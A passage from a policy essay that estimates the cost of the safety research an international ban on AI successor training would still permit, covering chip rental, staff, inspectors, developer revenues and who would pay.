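These points support different kinds of programme. A government could keep researchers from leaving by paying them to do unrelated work, as Western governments did with Soviet weapon scientists. The need for inspectors justifies research on monitoring, which carries comparatively little risk. Only the need for a safe way out justifies research on how to train better-behaved models, and that research has the worst spill-over. The objection is therefore strong against a broad programme designed to keep the AI industry content, and weaker against a small one limited to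 monitoring and the study of existing models.

### The case against a ban

Dodge and Hochberg oppose any arms control for AI. They expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American courts force American companies to obey. They argue that inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China the chips and manufacturing tools it needs. On this view, a permitted research channel would make a bad treaty slightly worse, because a cheating government could use it to explain away its laboratories.

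*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would race ahead if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its own leaders. That belief would remove most of the incentive to cheat, but many governments do not hold it, and one that puts the danger at 5 per cent may still take the risk if it thinks its rival will.

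A better reply is that inspectors could monitor a large model's training more easily than its uses, because training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Daley considers this a reasonable thing to monitor for the time being. Dodge and Hochberg's plan to deny China advanced chips also works only if the United States can find out where the chips go, and they concede that smuggling and rented computing already get around the existing controls. If governments can track chips well enough to make that plan work, they could use the same methods to help enforce a treaty.

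## What permitted research under an AI ban would cost

Nobody appears to have published a budget for the research that a ban on AI-driven successor training would still permit. Scher and colleagues estimate the cost of training existing models, but not the cost of the work their draft treaty would leave legal. The totals below are calculated from market prices and company accounts, with assumptions where neither exists.

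A permitted programme would have to pay for chips, researchers and inspectors. The chips and researchers would produce knowledge about how to make AI safe, and the inspectors would show whether other countries and companies are keeping to the ban. Developers would also give up revenue, which would not appear in the programme's budget. Since a research grant would not replace that revenue, its loss is the cost most likely to determine whether the companies consent.

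### Computing for a thousand runs

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. Suppose it manages 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows, would then take:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours

A thousand H100s would finish in 29 days. The price depends heavily on how the user rents the chips. A one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour per chip in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. For on-demand rental, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), written for Akash, which rents out chips, cites a market median of about $3.39. Amazon charged $5.97 for capacity booked and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

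The table gives the cost of one run in millions of dollars. Read in billions, the same figures are the cost of 1,000 runs.

| Effective speed (FLOP a second) | Chip-hours | At $2.35 | At $3.39 | At $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1,389,000 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 694,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 6 × 10¹⁴ | 463,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

A thousand runs a year would therefore cost between $1.1 billion and $8.3 billion, with $2.4 billion as a reasonable middle figure. They would use about 79,000 H100s all year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers that total the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the programme would need about 1.3 per cent of their computing.

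The figure of 1,000 runs is arbitrary, and many useful experiments are far smaller than the limit. At the median H100 price, all the small-model training in Anthropic's study of ten alignment faults would cost about $2,700, although running the agents cost more.

Larger projects need a lot of preparatory work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth went on the final training runs for the models it released. If each of the thousand permitted runs needed proportionally as much supporting work, the total cost would rise from $2.4 billion to $24 billion. But many of the permitted runs would be experiments, so multiplying the cost of every run by ten would overstate the total.

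A ban would also remove much of the demand for training chips, which should make them cheaper to rent. However, a programme that depended on annual votes, as stewardship does, might be able to make only short commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic as telling investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

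### Researchers and inspectors

Employing the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies would cost about $1.5 billion a year. This assumes $300,000 per person, based on the $150 an hour in Anthropic's study and a 2,000-hour work year.

Pay of $300,000 may be too little to keep the best staff. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic earned $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous twelve months, so it could afford to pay far more. At $1 million each, the same staff would cost $5 billion. A complete ban would give companies less reason to bid for these people, while a partial ban would leave the public programme competing with the companies for them.

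Inspection is harder to price because nobody has settled what inspectors would be looking for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) takes no position on where the boundary of forbidden research should lie. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and they also want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. If we assume 10,000 researchers and one inspector for every ten of them, inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, not counting equipment to monitor chips.

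Inspection could still matter more than its share of the budget suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries whose stock of chips keeps growing. As the stock grows, a cheating country could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the other would have less time to respond and both would need tighter monitoring. The agreement can hold only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, it can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

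Gan takes many of these inputs from a fictional scenario and assumes what each government stands to gain, so the exact number of months means little. The model still gives a reason to fund research into cheaper monitoring and to permit a safety programme. If each country commits to safety research that the other can verify, the modelled pause lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting.

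Computing, staff and inspectors would together cost $4.2 billion a year under the middle assumptions. That is a little more than the $3.3 billion the United States spends on the research side of stockpile stewardship, but the similarity is a coincidence.

### An estimate from the nuclear ratio

The nuclear precedent suggests a larger sum. Reis's planners expected stewardship to cost about as much as the testing programme it replaced, counting the whole weapons enterprise as part of that programme. The nearest equivalent in AI is a leading developer's current research spending.

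Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing allows a fairly good estimate. Tom's Hardware calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Doubling the latter figure gives $11.9 billion a year. The actual figure for 2026 is probably higher, because Anthropic's total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

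OpenAI is spending more. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In 2025, research and serving customers each took about half of the computing budget. If that split holds in 2026, OpenAI's research computing will cost about $25 billion. Matching both companies would then cost $37 billion a year, almost nine times the $4.2 billion estimate.

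These figures leave out most of the cost of staff. OpenAI's research and development expenses were $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, according to the technology site TechSpot. The remaining $8.6 billion covers salaries, other suppliers and anything else the company counts as research.

The ratio may be too high for AI. At $2.4 million a run, $25 billion would pay for more than 10,000 runs at the legal limit. Safety researchers might not have that many experiments worth doing, and each one could add to the spill-over. The companies also spend some of their research money only because their rivals are spending, and a ban that stopped everyone would remove that reason.

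The base also grows quickly. OpenAI's research computing cost about $5 billion in 2024, so a government that used the ratio would pay five times as much if it had waited two years. Washington had also been paying for the nuclear tests, so stewardship replaced one public expense with another. But investors and customers pay for AI research, so a government that matched their spending would take on a new expense.

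The ratio is more useful for estimating the cost of keeping the developers' researchers and chips as busy as they were before a ban. The laboratories got roughly that level of support in 1993. Research permitted under an AI ban could produce a good deal of safety knowledge for much less money.

### Public budgets and safety spending

Even the lower estimate is large compared with the sums under discussion for public AI safety bodies. If CAISI received the $84 million a year that IFP proposes as a minimum and spent all of it on computing, it could pay for about 36 runs at the limit. The $4.2 billion programme would cost 50 times that budget.

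It is hard to establish what developers spend on safety. Anthropic runs its computing as a single shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed devotes 5 per cent of its computing to safety. Five per cent of OpenAI's $50 billion would be $2.5 billion, about the price of the thousand runs. But Gan's figure is a modelling assumption and is not evidence of what OpenAI does.

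### What the developers would give up

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The revenue figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic includes sales that cloud partners make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains.

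A ban on training successors would let both companies keep selling their existing models, and at first it might increase their sales. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, and serving them took at most 27 per cent of its computing in the first half of the year. It could move chips from training to serving customers. But its competitors could do the same, and prices would probably fall. They were already falling in the third quarter, when price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second.

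The companies would lose much more in growth. OpenAI told investors in September that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. It expects $105 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If a ban held sales at September's level, the company would miss that forecast by $55 billion, or 13 times the yearly cost of the research programme.

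Lost revenue overstates the harm to OpenAI, because the company might miss its forecast anyway and would save money on research and on serving the customers it didn't gain. It expects to burn $40 billion of cash in 2027 even if revenue reaches $105 billion. Some of its investors might welcome a rule that curbed spending at all the companies at once.

Contracts for future computing make a stop more expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their chips, so most of their apparent capital spending is commitments to cloud providers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion. According to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July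 the figure was $856 billion.

| Yearly amount | Billions of dollars | Source or method |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed minimum for CAISI | 0.084 | IFP |
| 1,000 runs at the legal limit | 2.4 | Arithmetic from the median H100 price |
| Runs, staff and inspectors | 4.2 | Arithmetic, partly from assumed numbers |
| Anthropic's research computing | 11.9 | Estimate by Tom's Hardware for six months, doubled |
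| OpenAI's research computing in 2026 | 25 | Half of the total from Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2026 | 35 | One-third of the 2027 forecast in Reuters |
| Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace | 68 | Quarterly figure from Nolan, times four |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year to September 2027 | 70.7 | Observer |

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at its third-quarter level, it would not cover the $70.7 billion due in the following year, even before the company paid its staff. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its promised spending. Anthropic could survive a freeze for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It can also leave its contract with SpaceXAI at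 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, but most of its other large contracts don't give it that option.

The companies would therefore have more to lose from a later ban. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Companies that sign such contracts expect to grow, which depends largely on better models.

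Automated research is also part of what Anthropic is offering its shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making AI-driven self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. According to Rijo, an amended version adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration by AI. In November the company offered shares at prices valuing it at up to $1.02 trillion. People who paid those prices would have good reason to oppose a ban, whatever it offered researchers.

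In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone but might if the whole industry did. A government could therefore offer the companies a guarantee that their rivals will stop too, which would cost it little. The guarantee would not replace the lost growth, but it would remove the fear of losing customers to a competitor that carried on, which may be the larger concern for some executives.

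### Who would pay

A government could easily afford the research programme. At $4.2 billion a year, it would cost about a fifth as much as the American nuclear weapons account. Compensating OpenAI alone for a $55 billion shortfall would cost more than two and a half times as much as that account. Governments would probably not pay, and shareholders would bear the loss.

The developers could pay for the research instead. A levy of about 4 per cent on the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, at their third-quarter rate, would cover it. They could also contribute chips. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the computing, so some of its rented capacity might sit idle during a ban without saving the company money. The thousand runs would have needed less than 7 per cent of the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Using Anthropic's chips would greatly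 reduce the public cost, but it would give the company influence over which experiments went ahead, and the company could use the results in its products.

The members of an international ban would also have to divide the costs. Gan argues that mutual restraint leaves both countries better off and that part of the gain can pay for verification. The MIRI draft makes verification more expensive by requiring both American and Chinese inspectors at permitted runs of more than 10²² FLOP. Each government would probably want to pay its own inspectors, since it would have little reason to trust those paid by its rival. The governments could more easily fund safety research jointly, because both would want the results.

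### A programme that needs the ban

People who work in a permitted programme would come to depend on its budget for their salaries, equipment and careers, and they would also write the reports that legislators use to decide whether to renew the programme.

Staff in an AI programme would have a reason to keep finding questions that needed study, a difficulty that stewardship did not face. A weapons laboratory director could report every year that the warheads were sound and still receive funding, because the warheads kept ageing. If AI safety researchers reported that they had solved the problem, governments would have grounds to lift the ban, and the programme would lose its purpose.

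Researchers employed by the developers would face the opposite pressure. Many would hold shares that could rise sharply if the ban ended, so they might declare success too early. Governments could reduce both biases by giving the final assessment to people whose pay depended on neither the programme nor the companies, and by guaranteeing the researchers work after the ban. Governments might struggle to find enough independent assessors, since most people who understand the systems have worked for the programme or the companies.

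Dependence on the programme could also protect the ban. American weapons officials called explosive tests unnecessary after Trump's 2025 order. An AI safety workforce with secure funding might similarly resist a politician who wanted to restart forbidden training for reasons unrelated to safety.

Multi-year contracts would make chips cheaper and help retain staff, but they would also give more people an interest in renewal. If a government tried to win the developers' consent by taking over their computing leases, it could take on obligations lasting decades, since some of Anthropic's run to 2045. The easiest way to justify having so many chips would then be to approve more research. A fixed term of about five years would limit that pressure, although some of the best researchers might leave before it ended.
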